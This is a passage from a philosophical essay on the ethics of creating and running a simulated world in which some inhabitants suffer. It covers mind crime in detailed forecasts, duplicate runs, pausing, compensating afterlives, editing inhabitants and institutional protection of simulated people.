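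Vance thinks we have a duty not to be complicit in harming innocent people, and that ordinary parents violate it too, because an American child has a 15–20% chance of committing serious violence or abuse. This is less convincing, because ordinary parents don't select for violence and can try to bring up a child who won't hurt anyone. The creator is much more like Karen, because she knows what Victor will do and chooses a program in which he does it.

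### Excuses for a creator who knew

A theodicy is an attempt to explain how a good God could allow evil. Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, applies the idea to simulators. He supposes that we live in a simulation and that a civilisation advanced enough to build it would probably be morally advanced too. He asks how such creators could have made a world with so much suffering.

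He thinks the simulators could have an excuse if they couldn't fully predict or control the simulation. Beings that matter morally might have appeared for the first time in our simulation, without warning. Or the simulators might have expected to learn something that would do enough good to outweigh the suffering, which he compares with the utilitarian case for using animals in medical research. If they had complete knowledge and control, he thinks they would have had nothing to learn by running the simulation, and the only plausible explanation would be that they forgot about it and left it running unsupervised.

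The creator of World A can't say she had no warning or that she forgot. She could say she ran it to learn something, but only if her forecast left out something important. Even if that knowledge were valuable, the excuse would persuade only people who already think benefits to others can justify what happens to the 50. A creator who had to run the program to get the forecast would have a different problem.

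Gualeni adds that creators with complete control could edit or rewind the simulation so that, as far as the inhabitants' experience is concerned, the suffering never happened. This seems mistaken if the inhabitants were conscious the first time. Removing Ruth's memory of a beating would stop her from suffering over it later, but she would still have been in pain during the beating.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, replies to Chalmers, who argues that life in a large, stable simulation wouldn't be much worse than life in an unsimulated world. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be worse because somebody would be responsible for all the suffering. If our creators can't prevent it, he thinks they are "pathetic" and have made a terrible design mistake. He thinks it more likely that they could prevent it and prefer not to, which would make them cruel or grossly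 irresponsible. He compares this with the death of a child, which is worse if it results from murder or neglect than from an accident nobody could have foreseen.

On a theory that counts only welfare, World A is equally bad whether someone chose to run it or a computer fault started the program, because Ruth's life is at −100 either way. A consequentialist who also counts wrongs could agree with Schwitzgebel that the chosen version is worse. But the creator's basic reason for leaving the program off is what will happen to the 50. The callousness of running World A can't be that reason, because running it is callous only if there is already a strong reason not to.

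Schwitzgebel argues that creators owe benevolence to the people they create, since they are responsible for those people's existence and for their happiness or misery. He considers two religious replies to his complaint about our world. Leibniz held that God made the best of all possible worlds, and Eleonore Stump suggests that God allows each person only the suffering that gives that person the best chance to flourish. Schwitzgebel doesn't think the evidence supports either claim. The creator of World A could make a modest version of Leibniz's claim, because none of her options has a higher total, but she couldn't make any version of Stump's, because the table shows that the 50 get nothing good in return for their suffering.

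## Predicting by running, and running twice

The creator has the figures before she starts either program, so somebody must have worked them out. If the only way to do that was to run World A, the 50 had already suffered by the time she read how badly their lives would go.

### Outcomes with no shortcut

You can work out where the minute hand of a clock will point a million minutes from now without following it minute by minute. You divide a million by 60 and move the hand forward by the remainder. Other deterministic processes appear to have no such shortcut, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls them computationally irreducible. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a grid of black and white cells in which the colours of three neighbouring cells in one row determine the colour of the cell below them. The rule is simple, but the pattern that grows from a single black cell is so irregular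 that the only known way to find the colour of a cell far down the middle of the grid is, more or less, to work through the rows above it.

Much of what happens in World A is probably irreducible too. If a cruel neighbour causes Ruth pain, that may depend on a chance meeting, which depended on who was late that morning, and so on back to the starting state. The quickest way to learn what happens to her at 30 may be to calculate the 29 years before it.

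This doesn't show that the calculation would hurt anyone, because a forecast could in principle take as much computation as the simulation without going through anything like Ruth's thoughts. The worry also depends on a claim about what an accurate model of a person has to be like.

### When the forecast is a person

In *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares predicting people with predicting planets. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and to do this they had to model a simplified Uranus from moment to moment. A program that predicted a human equally well might have to model a simplified human in the same way. It would have to predict that the person will claim to be conscious, and it might get this right because something in the model produces the claim for much the same reasons as the person does. Yudkowsky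 concludes that the most accurate model may itself be a person, though perhaps not the person it models.

There could also be many such models. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on an AI safety reference site, describes a machine that considers thousands or millions of hypotheses about a man called Fred, who may be unhappy. The hypotheses in which Fred suffers might themselves suffer while the machine runs them, and the machine would end each one when new evidence counted against it.

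Nick Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime". His example, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12*, is an AI that simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. Since nobody outside the computer would notice, Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that regulators may need to monitor harms entirely within an AI's private thought.

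The creator runs the same risk with any forecast that is detailed enough, whether an AI or her own staff prepares it. Suppose she agrees with Chalmers that World A's inhabitants would be conscious because of how the parts of the running program affect one another. A forecast that follows all those parts step by step has the same organisation, so she has to think that its inhabitants would be conscious too, even if its only purpose is prediction. If she instead sides with Godfrey-Smith and doubts that the inhabitants of either would be conscious, then World A probably has no victims.

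A defender of harmless forecasting could answer that a good model would be more abstract than this. Arbital grants that an efficient model might consider a range of possibilities for a person without ever representing one exact human being. Yudkowsky asks how anyone knows that this would prevent consciousness, since the elements marked "abstract" still interact with the rest. He is right that our ignorance shouldn't reassure us, but it isn't evidence of suffering either, and a forecaster who treated every statistical model of a crowd as a group of real people could hardly forecast anything.

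A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay applies the idea to free will. A godlike being who fixed everyone's life story in advance would have to model people so well that the models were people, and those first people would have lived lives that nobody had planned. The commenter also imagines an opponent replying that good models of behaviour might not be people. If the comment is right, a creator who knows exactly what Ruth will go through can only decide whether it should happen again, because a model of her has already gone through it.

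### A test with one-sided errors

Yudkowsky proposes a test, which he calls a nonperson predicate, to identify models that are safe to run. For any computation, it returns either "not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for a computation that isn't a person, but it must never return "not a person" for one that is.

| | Answer: "not a person" | Answer: "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
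| The computation is a person | Must never happen | Acceptable |
| The computation is not a person | Correct and useful | Acceptable, but the forecaster loses a harmless model |

The rule is one-sided because rejecting a harmless model makes a forecast somewhat less accurate, while approving a model that is a person could give that person a life like Ruth's. A forecaster could apply several tests and go ahead if any one of them returned "not a person", provided that none of them ever returned that result for a person.

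A test that always returns "don't know" satisfies the rule but is useless. Yudkowsky admits that he has no nontrivial test. A useful one would have to approve models that predict people fairly well, and it is hard to see how anyone could design it without knowing something definite about what consciousness requires. Arbital adds a more technical obstacle. If programs of some kind can carry out any computation, it isn't safe to approve that kind as a whole. Even a model of gravity could in principle contain huge systems of bodies that work as a computer and run a person. The test also mustn't commit mind crime itself, as the commenter Butnaru points out, so it can't work by running a program and asking whether it feels conscious.

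Yudkowsky switches between "not conscious" and "not a person", but the difference matters for World A if some of the 50 are infants. A creator who wants to avoid hurting anyone needs a test for computations that certainly feel nothing, and that test might approve fewer models than a test for nonpersons.

### Forecasts with nobody in them

The creator can decide about World A without knowing anything about Ruth. Doctors know roughly how many patients in a thousand will react badly to a common drug because researchers have counted past cases. Similarly, if a health ministry knows that its unequal policy leaves 5% of a population of 1,000 untreated, and that the untreated disease is agonising, it can expect 50 terrible lives without simulating anyone who could suffer.

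Irreducible processes often allow coarse forecasts of this kind. About half the cells in the middle column of Rule 30 are black, as far down as anyone has counted, but finding the colour of a particular cell takes a long calculation.

A welfare-focused theorist needs to know only how many lives there will be at each level of welfare. A theorist who believes in a right against a life not worth living needs little more, because the creator already knows that running World A would violate that right about 50 times. (Contractualists disagree about how much it matters that the creator doesn't know whose rights would be violated.) A detailed forecast would therefore add little to the case against World A, and producing it could create the lives the creator is deciding whether to create.

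Defending World B may require more detail if the defence relies on each inhabitant being glad to exist. A creator searching for a starting state that everyone in it will endorse may have to compute the lives in the states she rejects.

Suppose one candidate program in ten contains no lives like Ruth's, and each of the others contains 50. If she tests candidates at random by computing them in full, she will compute an average of nine bad programs, with 450 such lives in total, before she finds a good one. Anyone who saw only the program she ended up running would think her choice was blameless.

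Coarse forecasts also need data. The ministry can count real patients, but the creator of a world very unlike ours has no existing population to draw on. She could estimate the rate in World A by running a random sample of 100 inhabitants, but she should expect five of them to suffer as Ruth does.

### One experience or two

Suppose somebody has already run World A once, perhaps as a forecast. The 50 have already suffered. Whether the creator would make things worse by running it again depends on how much experience two identical runs contain.

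In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two streams of experience or one. He calls the first view Duplication, on which the two streams feel exactly alike. On the second, Unification, a single experience has two physical bases, much as a novel is one work however many copies are printed. Deterministic programs make the question practical. If two computers start the same program from the same state, and the program includes the inhabitants' surroundings, they will go through the same sequence of states.

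Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by showing what follows from denying it. If Unification is true, someone who copies a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, so the pain gives her no reason not to make the copy. Torturing a person would add none either if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. These conclusions are hard to believe even if the universe is small. In an infinite universe, where random processes have some chance of producing any brain state, every possible human experience occurs somewhere whatever we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure.

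He also argues that if identical experiences count only once, it would be hard to explain how we learn anything by measuring. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 kelvin, and others will get 3.1 by mistake. If the true figure is 2.7, many more of them will get 2.7, which is why our getting 2.7 is evidence for it. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of reading either number occurs exactly once, so the right answer would be no more common than the wrong one.

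In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a contributor who signed himself Bruno called the infinite-universe argument "wishful thinking". A theory can have unwelcome moral results and still be true. But both sides agree about the physical facts, so Bostrom thinks the claim that there are two experiences is partly a claim about what follows for ethics and evidence. The argument about measurement doesn't appeal to morality.

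Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, which surgeons swap piece by piece. If you are one of the brains, you never seem to move, but you finish on the other side. Zuboff apparently inferred that you had been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that at every stage there are two lumps of brain matter, each of which has an experience.

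Duplication is harder to defend when it isn't clear how many computers there are. Suppose World A is running on a machine with thick copper wires, and an engineer slides a thin insulating sheet lengthwise through every wire and component. This makes two thinner machines, side by side, carrying the same signals as before. Bostrom accepts that this doubles the amount of experience, so the engineer has added 50 lives like Ruth's. He explains that before the sheet went in, current could have flowed around a blockage in one half by passing through the other, but now each half would respond to its own inputs. It still seems odd that so much suffering should depend on what the current would have done if something had gone wrong.

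If the sheet is leaky, so that signals cross it at random, Bostrom thinks there could be a fractional quantity of experience. If there is one and a half times the usual amount, a total-view theorist can multiply and score World A at 21,000, but it is much less clear what half a claim would be, or who would hold it. Bostrom points out that fractions would arise even without Duplication. A single computer with unreliable parts might get every step right by luck, and it would be just as hard to say whether the computer had fully run the program.

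Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, try to avoid the slicing problem by weighting a simulated mind by the energy its computation uses. They use this weighting to estimate how likely we are to live in a simulation. It would be a strange measure of suffering, because a creator could halve the weight given to Ruth's pain by buying a computer that used half the electricity.

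The slicing case shows that Duplication needs a better account of when one computer becomes two. But it gives little support to Unification, which has implausible results even for two separate machines in different countries. Duplication seems more likely, and Bostrom and Shulman tentatively accept it for repeated runs of a program.

### World A, run twice

| Two runs of World A | Duplication | Unification |
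|---|---|---|
| Good lives | 1,900 | 950 |
| Lives not worth living | 100 | 50 |
| Total welfare | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| People wronged | 100 | 50 |

The last row assumes that each stream of experience belongs to a different person. Bostrom deliberately sets aside the question of whether it does. If one Ruth has both streams, then under Duplication there are 50 people with two complaints each, and the creator has still committed 100 violations of the right against a life not worth living.

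If Unification is true, the second run makes nothing morally worse. It adds no experience, so every welfare-focused theorist's score stays the same. It also gives nobody a life, so it doesn't repeat the wrong that rights theorists see in giving Ruth a terrible one. A creator who had just computed a complete forecast of World A could therefore run it without doing further harm, but she would have little reason to, since the 950 good lives wouldn't be new either.

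The exemption covers only exact repetition. If the starting state changes even slightly, the second run soon contains experiences that the first did not, and some of them may be agonising.

Under Duplication, every run has its own victims. Engineers often run important programs on several machines at once in case one fails. With two backup machines, World A would contain 150 lives like Ruth's instead of 50. Running it again to check a result or find a bug would add 50 more. A saved copy adds none until somebody runs it. Bostrom and Shulman think that running a program in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience, so a faster computer wouldn't reduce the suffering.

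On the total view, the backups would be good. Three runs score 42,000, and the creator ought to keep rerunning World A if the electricity costs little. Someone who finds this absurd might say that an exact repeat of a good life adds less value than a new one, because it adds no variety. It would be hard to say the same about pain, because each Ruth is going through it for the first time.

A creator who is unsure about Duplication can't assume that backups are harmless. If she thinks it has an 80% chance of being true, a second run kept as a backup adds an expected 40 lives like Ruth's and only protects her against a crash.

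### Programs that nobody runs

A more radical claim is that the inhabitants of a deterministic program exist whether or not anyone runs it. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a mind, as a computational process, may exist wherever something performs the computation, just as the number 12 is wherever there are 12 apples or 12 matches. The science fiction writer Greg Egan's "dust theory" extends this idea to randomly scattered events that happen to match a mind's successive states. Others think no physical events are necessary. They would say that if World A's history exists as a mathematical object, so does Ruth's pain.

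If that were true, the creator could claim that she didn't give Ruth her life and couldn't have spared her from it, since leaving the program off would protect nobody. Under Duplication, she might still add another stream of the same suffering by running the program, but under Unification even the first run would add none.

This excuse covers far too much. A complete physical description of a colleague being punched is as much a mathematical object as World A, so anyone who punched him could say that his pain existed anyway. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's objection about abstract objects also applies to an unrun program. Turchin and colleagues note that if random minds are as common as some versions of the theory imply, we can't prove that we aren't among them. If we are, our reasoning is random too, including the reasoning that persuaded us of the theory.

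Bruno accepted that every experience occurs but thought that ethics still applies, because some histories are more common than others. On a view like his, the creator might not be able to bring Ruth's suffering into existence, but she could perhaps make it more common, and that would be a reason to leave World A off.

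## What the creator owes once the program runs

Suppose the creator runs World A anyway. Its inhabitants now exist, and she can stop the program, change it or leave it alone. She might think she owes them nothing more, since without her they would never have lived.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, give an example of what they call the objection from existential debt. You build a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000, and it costs $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that it deserves to go on existing as much as you do. You answer that it owes you its life and should be thankful for the time it has had.

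People can defend eating humanely raised meat in much the same way. A steer has a happy life on lush hills, and the rancher would never have bred it if he hadn't planned to kill it, so its life and death taken together are good for it overall. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure how well this argument works for steers, but they reject it for the robot. They compare the robot's owner with Ana and Vijay, who raise a happy son until his ninth birthday and then decide they would rather have a boat. Ana and Vijay can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. In their defence, they say they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying for him until he was 18.

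The comparative account of harm explains why this defence fails. Whatever we say about whether being born was better for the boy than never existing, he has a future on his ninth birthday, and killing him leaves him much worse off than letting him live. His parents made two choices, and the first being good for him doesn't excuse the second. The same applies to the inhabitants of World A. It was hard to say whether starting the program could be worse for any of them, but once it is running, each has a life that can go better or worse. The objection doesn't apply to Ruth at all, because it covers only beings whose existence has been worthwhile overall.

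Schwitzgebel and Garza think that creating someone increases what we owe them. An employer's duties to an employee are usually too weak a model. A parent's duties come closer if the new mind depends on its maker for support, though unlike a child, it might have mature judgement from the start. For a simulated world, the best comparison may be a god, since whoever runs it can adjust minds, resurrect the dead and go back to a save point. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that this person would have "the obligations of a god", probably including a duty to ensure that the inhabitants don't suffer needlessly. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, add a comparison with pet owners, who choose to make an animal dependent on them.

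What the creator owes depends largely on which suffering is needless. The game designer Richard Bartle, in an article on the University of Essex website, argues that creators have to allow some suffering. He thinks characters with free will must have developed morals, which they couldn't have done if nothing bad could happen to them. Even if he is right, this justifies far less suffering than World A contains, because the inhabitants of World B presumably have morals too, and they suffer only 2 units each.

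Keeping a world running may also be expensive. If money runs short, the creator is better placed than most parents, because she can run the program at half speed. The inhabitants won't notice, since their thoughts and clocks slow down together.

### World A at the halfway point

Suppose the creator has second thoughts when World A is half finished. All thousand inhabitants are alive and nobody else will be born. So far, 950 of them have each had a net 10 units of welfare, with 10 still to come. The other 50 have each had a net −40, with −60 still to come.

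| Option | Still to come for the 950 | Still to come for the 50 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the program continue | +9,500 | −3,000 | +6,500 |
| Stop it for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only the 50 | +9,500 | 0 | +9,500 |

(The last row assumes that removal is painless and that the 950 are no worse off for it.)

On the total view, a creator who can only stop or continue should continue. Giving extra weight to negative lifetimes can change this. Continuing is better than stopping only if the weight is below about 3.2, whereas running World A in full was better than running nothing at any weight below 3.8. The thresholds differ because the second half of the program has a worse balance of good and bad than the first. At a weight of 3.5, the creator was right to prefer World A to running nothing, but she should switch it off now.

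The procreation asymmetry supports the opposite conclusion, because it discounts the good only in new lives, and the 950 already exist. So someone who would have refused to start World A could consistently want it to continue.

Rights theorists can disagree about this too. The inhabitants have full moral status, so they presumably have a right not to be killed, and stopping the program for good would kill all of them. If that right is a constraint, the creator may not kill the 950 to spare the 50. A contractualist who compares individual burdens might reach the opposite conclusion, because Ruth faces another 60 units of suffering if the program continues, while nobody loses more than 10 units of good if it stops. A defender of the constraint can reply that the wrong of killing someone doesn't depend on how much good they had left. Killing an old man with only a few pleasant weeks to live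 is still a grave wrong.

It might matter whether the creator hurts Ruth by leaving the program on or merely allows her to suffer, but this distinction is hard to apply to computers. If World A runs until somebody switches it off, leaving it alone looks like allowing her to suffer. If it stops unless the creator presses a key every morning, pressing the key looks like causing her another day of pain. It would be strange if the creator's obligations depended so much on how the switch works. She started the program and controls it, so she seems responsible for what happens either way.

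On the total view, removing only the 50 is the best option in the table, but this ranking doesn't account for what they want. If Ruth understands her situation and asks to die, she waives her right not to be killed, and the creator has a strong reason to do as she asks. If she is an infant, a guardian would have to decide, and the case for euthanasia would be very strong because she faces 60 units of suffering and nothing good. But if Ruth wants to live anyway, killing her would wrong her, even though her remaining welfare is negative.

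All this assumes that the creator can't relieve Ruth's pain. Gizmodo describes Sandberg's proposal that scientists give virtual painkillers to virtual mice. A creator who could do the same for Ruth would have no excuse for killing her instead.

### Pauses and saved copies

A creator who hasn't made up her mind can pause the program. The inhabitants feel nothing during the pause and don't notice it afterwards, because the next step follows from the last one as it would have without the pause. Ruth's pain stops while the creator looks for a remedy, and the 950 lose nothing as long as the program resumes.

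Bartle asks whether it would be all right to switch off a world of billions if we saved a copy at that moment. Perhaps we wouldn't have murdered anyone, because we might one day restart the world exactly as it was. He also asks what happens if we no longer have the original software, and leaves both questions open.

Sandberg's remarks in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* suggest part of an answer. He thinks death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and irreversibly stops someone's experience and identity. A saved copy can make the stopping reversible, but that doesn't excuse a creator who never intends to restart the program. A man who froze his neighbours and never meant to thaw them could hardly defend himself by saying that somebody else might. The creator has only paused World A if she has the means and a definite plan to restart it. If she has neither, the 950 lose as much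 as if she had deleted them, except that someone else may find the file and restart it, which would be impossible if the software were lost.

Old copies are less useful. Sandberg describes an emulation (a software copy of a brain) that dies and is restored from a backup, losing its memories since the backup was made. He calls this a partial death and thinks it doesn't seem as bad as an ordinary one. That is plausible if the emulation loses an afternoon. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly suggest that if a being splits into five, each with all its memories, and one of them dies ten minutes later, this seems less tragic than the death of someone unique. Restoring World A from a copy made on its first day would be much worse, because the 950 would lose everything they had learned since then and would no longer know the people they had come to love.

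Restoring Ruth wouldn't help her either, because it doesn't undo the pain she has already felt. A forum post called *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* begins with a man who is tortured and then restored as though the torture had never happened, and the poster is fairly sure this is wrong. If the creator reruns the program from the first day without changing anything, Ruth will go through her first 40 units of suffering again.

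Stopping the program carelessly could itself cause suffering. Turchin and colleagues point out that parts of a computer go on calculating for a few milliseconds after it loses power. In a fast enough simulation, those milliseconds could amount to years, and different regions might disappear at different times, perhaps starting with the stars. To fit a year into three milliseconds, though, the program would have to run about ten billion times faster than the world outside. The creator can easily guard against this by halting every part of the program at the same step before she turns off the machine.

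### An artificial heaven

Sandberg mentions to Merali one way that creators could make amends to simulated people who have lived with poverty and bad health care. When the simulation ends, the creators could transfer them to another one where they lead pleasurable lives. Merali remarks that this sounds like sending people to heaven, and Sandberg concedes that the idea is borrowed.

Suppose each of the 50 reaches the end of World A with a welfare of −100 and then has an afterlife worth +130. Each now has a lifetime welfare of +30, more than any of the 950, and World A's total rises from 14,000 to 20,500.

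This answers several objections. No inhabitant now has a life not worth living, so the creator no longer violates the right against being given one. World A also meets Adams's condition about miserable lives. There are no negative lifetimes left for a consequentialist to give extra weight to, and the asymmetry, used as a scoring rule, no longer counts against the program.

Other objections remain because they concern the suffering itself. Strict negative utilitarians still count 9,750 units of it. Someone who gives extra weight to every episode of suffering will find World A slightly easier to accept, since it is now better than running nothing at any weight below about 3.1, compared with 2.4 before. On the non-comparative account, the creator has still harmed each of the 50 by 100 units. Shiffrin's objection to unconsented harm also still applies, because the afterlife is a pure benefit.

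I think the most damaging complaint is that the creator made the 50 wait. If she has a heaven ready at the halfway point, she can transfer Ruth immediately, which would spare Ruth 60 units of suffering and let her finish at +90 instead of +30. Compensation is a good response to harm that nobody can now prevent, but a creator who can still prevent the harm can't use a promise of compensation to justify waiting until the end of the run to collect all her data.

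A promised afterlife also does nothing to improve Ruth's life until the creator provides it, and if the creator's funding runs out first, she will get nothing.

The creator would also have to decide which version of each person to transfer. If someone has Alzheimer's disease at the end of her life, it seems unfair to send her to paradise without her memories, so perhaps the creator should use an earlier version. The creator would then have to choose whether that version comes from before or after she fell in love, had a child, changed her religion or went through something traumatic. Sandberg told Merali that perhaps creators should resurrect copies of people "at all points in their life".

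In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Henri Kluytmans suggested that anyone powerful enough to simulate a universe could merge a person's backups into one healthy state containing all her memories, once somebody had defined "healthy". Sandberg (1998) replied in *Ethics of being a Creator* that this didn't follow. Kluytmans's suggestion does seem doubtful, because a person's beliefs before and after a religious conversion can contradict each other, and having all her memories wouldn't determine which beliefs the merged person should hold.

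If the purpose is to compensate someone, the creator has fewer options than Sandberg suggests, because the person who enters heaven has to be the one who suffered. A copy of Ruth from before her illness has nothing to be compensated for, and giving that copy 130 units of good would do nothing for the woman who was ill. So the creator should transfer the latest version of Ruth and repair as much of the damage as possible. Copies from every stage of her life might all be glad to exist, and on the total view each would be a gain, but most of them would be new beneficiaries, not the person who suffered.

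### Turning off experience during pain

Turchin and colleagues suggest that even a benevolent AI might simulate the past if it switched off the inhabitants' experiences whenever their pain became intense. During those periods they would be philosophical zombies, beings that behave as if they were conscious but feel nothing. Afterwards they could have faint, false memories of pain.

A health ministry might like this idea because the patients would act exactly as if they had suffered, so the results would be the same. How much it would help Ruth depends on the threshold. If 90 of her 100 units of suffering come from intense pain, she would end up at −10 instead of −100. That is far better, but her life still wouldn't be worth living, because there is nothing good in it. If she is an infant in constant agony, she would never be conscious at all, and the creator would in effect have replaced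 her with something that feels nothing.

Such a switch might also be impossible to build. If Chalmers is right about what experience depends on, the creator can't remove Ruth's pain without changing the processing. The creator would have to substitute another process that produces the same screams, perhaps by playing back a recording. But making the recording might require a detailed forecast of Ruth, and running that forecast could itself produce pain. Checking whether the switch had worked would be just as hard, since Ruth would behave as though she were suffering and later say that she had been.

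The false memories matter too, because if Ruth dreads the next attack because she remembers the last one, her dread is real suffering, even if the attack wasn't. Painkillers would be better for her because she would feel relief and know that she felt it, even though they would change her behaviour and so might spoil the ministry's results.

### Editing the program

Besides giving Ruth simulated painkillers, the creator could make other edits, such as curing her disease, moving a cruel neighbour to another town, or changing how much pain an injury causes. These edits help Ruth in the ordinary sense of making her better off than she would otherwise be, because the same woman goes on living.

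Ending Ruth's suffering may still come too late to make her life worth living. If the creator ends all of it at the halfway point and changes nothing else, she will finish at −40. To finish above zero, she would need more than 40 extra units of good in her remaining years, and the fortunate inhabitants get only 25 in their whole lives. To satisfy the right against a life not worth living, the creator would therefore have to end her suffering and also give her something like the artificial heaven.

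Changing Ruth's mind is riskier than changing her surroundings. Schwitzgebel and Garza note that designers might be able to set an AI's default level of happiness, and a small adjustment could be much like treating depression. But suppose the creator deletes Ruth's memories, gives her new values and a cheerful temperament, and keeps only her name and her place in the program. It would be more accurate to say that Ruth has died and a happy stranger has replaced her. On the total view this might be an excellent result, since the stranger's future is better than Ruth's would have been. A rights theorist will say that the creator killed one person and created another, and that the stranger's happiness does not compensate Ruth.

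The creator might leave a simulated person's suffering in place and change her so that she wants it. Schwitzgebel and Garza object to building minds with a desire to sacrifice themselves. Installing such a desire partway through a life seems worse, because the person already has desires of her own, presumably including a desire for the pain to stop.

Editing the starting state and rerunning the program is no better a way to help Ruth. The new run may contain nobody who suffers as she did, but it may also contain mostly different people, and it does nothing for the Ruth who suffered in the original run.

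Edits also make the creator's forecast out of date, because it covered how the 950 would fare if nobody interfered with World A. Once she cures Ruth, Ruth may take a job that somebody else would have had, or marry a man who would have married somebody else. The new future is as fixed as the old one, but the creator doesn't know what it contains, and finding out in detail might mean running it. She can reduce the risk by changing as little as possible, saving the program's state first and pausing if things go badly. But the uncertainty doesn't excuse doing nothing when she is certain that Ruth will otherwise suffer another 60 units.

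### Vulnerability and the people in charge

All these remedies depend on what the creator is willing to do. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that this dependence is a moral problem even if a simulated person never suffers much. He starts with a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, on which one person, B, is vulnerable to another, A, if:

1. B lacks something she needs in order to flourish.
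2. B can get it only from A.
3. A has the discretion to withhold it.

Chomanski treats this as the extreme case and allows for degrees. B is less vulnerable if several independent people could give her what she needs, if she needs it less, or if rules limit A's discretion. Simulated people are close to the extreme because anyone with access to the computer can erase or alter them. They are as vulnerable as small children, and permanently so, even though they may have adult minds. Nobody asks them beforehand whether they accept this vulnerability, whereas adults who fall in love or board a plane choose to be vulnerable.

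To test whether creating such people is wrong, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo turned into a child with a high chance of a decent life. The genie will also put a device in the child's body that lets Balthasar change the child's moods, intelligence or personality, or kill the child instantly, by pressing a button. In one version, Balthasar and everyone else in his world can always be relied on to do what justice requires, and Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept. In the other, people are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy hurting one another, and accepting would clearly be wrong. The child is equally vulnerable in both versions, so Chomanski concludes that what matters is how we can expect people to use their power.

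Real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski thinks the permissibility of creating simulated people depends largely on institutions. He is doubtful about most of the obvious ones, and his general complaint is that the officials who run them are no more virtuous than the people they supervise. Special interests could capture a licensing system for creators. Several studies have found that child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that research review boards protect the people in experiments. The American Animal Welfare Act leaves out rats and mice, the animals laboratories use most.

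He prefers to protect simulated people through competition. If they can do useful work, they can earn money and pay agencies to protect them, and an agency that neglects its clients will lose them to a rival. Countries could also compete for them as taxpaying citizens. He admits that this won't work for simulated cats and dogs, which can't sign contracts. He suggests letting people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, although this would give those people a reason to hope for abuse.

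The argument is fairly convincing for World B. Its inhabitants have good lives, and the main danger is that someone will interfere with them or switch them off. It is less clear that competition would protect them, because they live in a sealed simulation and may not know that a computer runs it or that they should hire somebody to guard it. They also produce nothing that outsiders would pay for, unless somebody arranges for them to work. Allowing outsiders to sue also seems more useful in their case.

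World A is a harder test if nobody ever abuses the 50 and they suffer from a disease that follows from the starting state. Paying a different agency wouldn't help Ruth, because the program will produce the same disease on any computer. She is also in too much pain to earn anything, so a market in protection would serve her worst of all. Chomanski can fairly reply that he set out to solve a different problem, since he assumes from the start that creators can prevent gratuitous suffering. The genie's offer also includes a high chance of a decent life, which Ruth never had. A perfectly just Balthasar who had seen the table would reject World A.

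Chomanski's definition is still useful if somebody has already started the program and can edit it. Ruth needs relief, only the creator can provide it, and the creator can refuse. No abuse of power caused her disease, but it would be an abuse of power to leave her in pain when giving her a painkiller would take almost no effort. Institutions could help, for example by requiring the creator to treat her.

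If the creator can't edit the program, the most an institution can do for the 50 after it starts is end their lives or everyone's. Only someone with the authority to keep World A from running could have protected them. An official who has seen the table can refuse the creator a licence for World A without judging her character. That matters because Chomanski has good reasons to distrust officials who have to decide whether a particular person would be a kind guardian.
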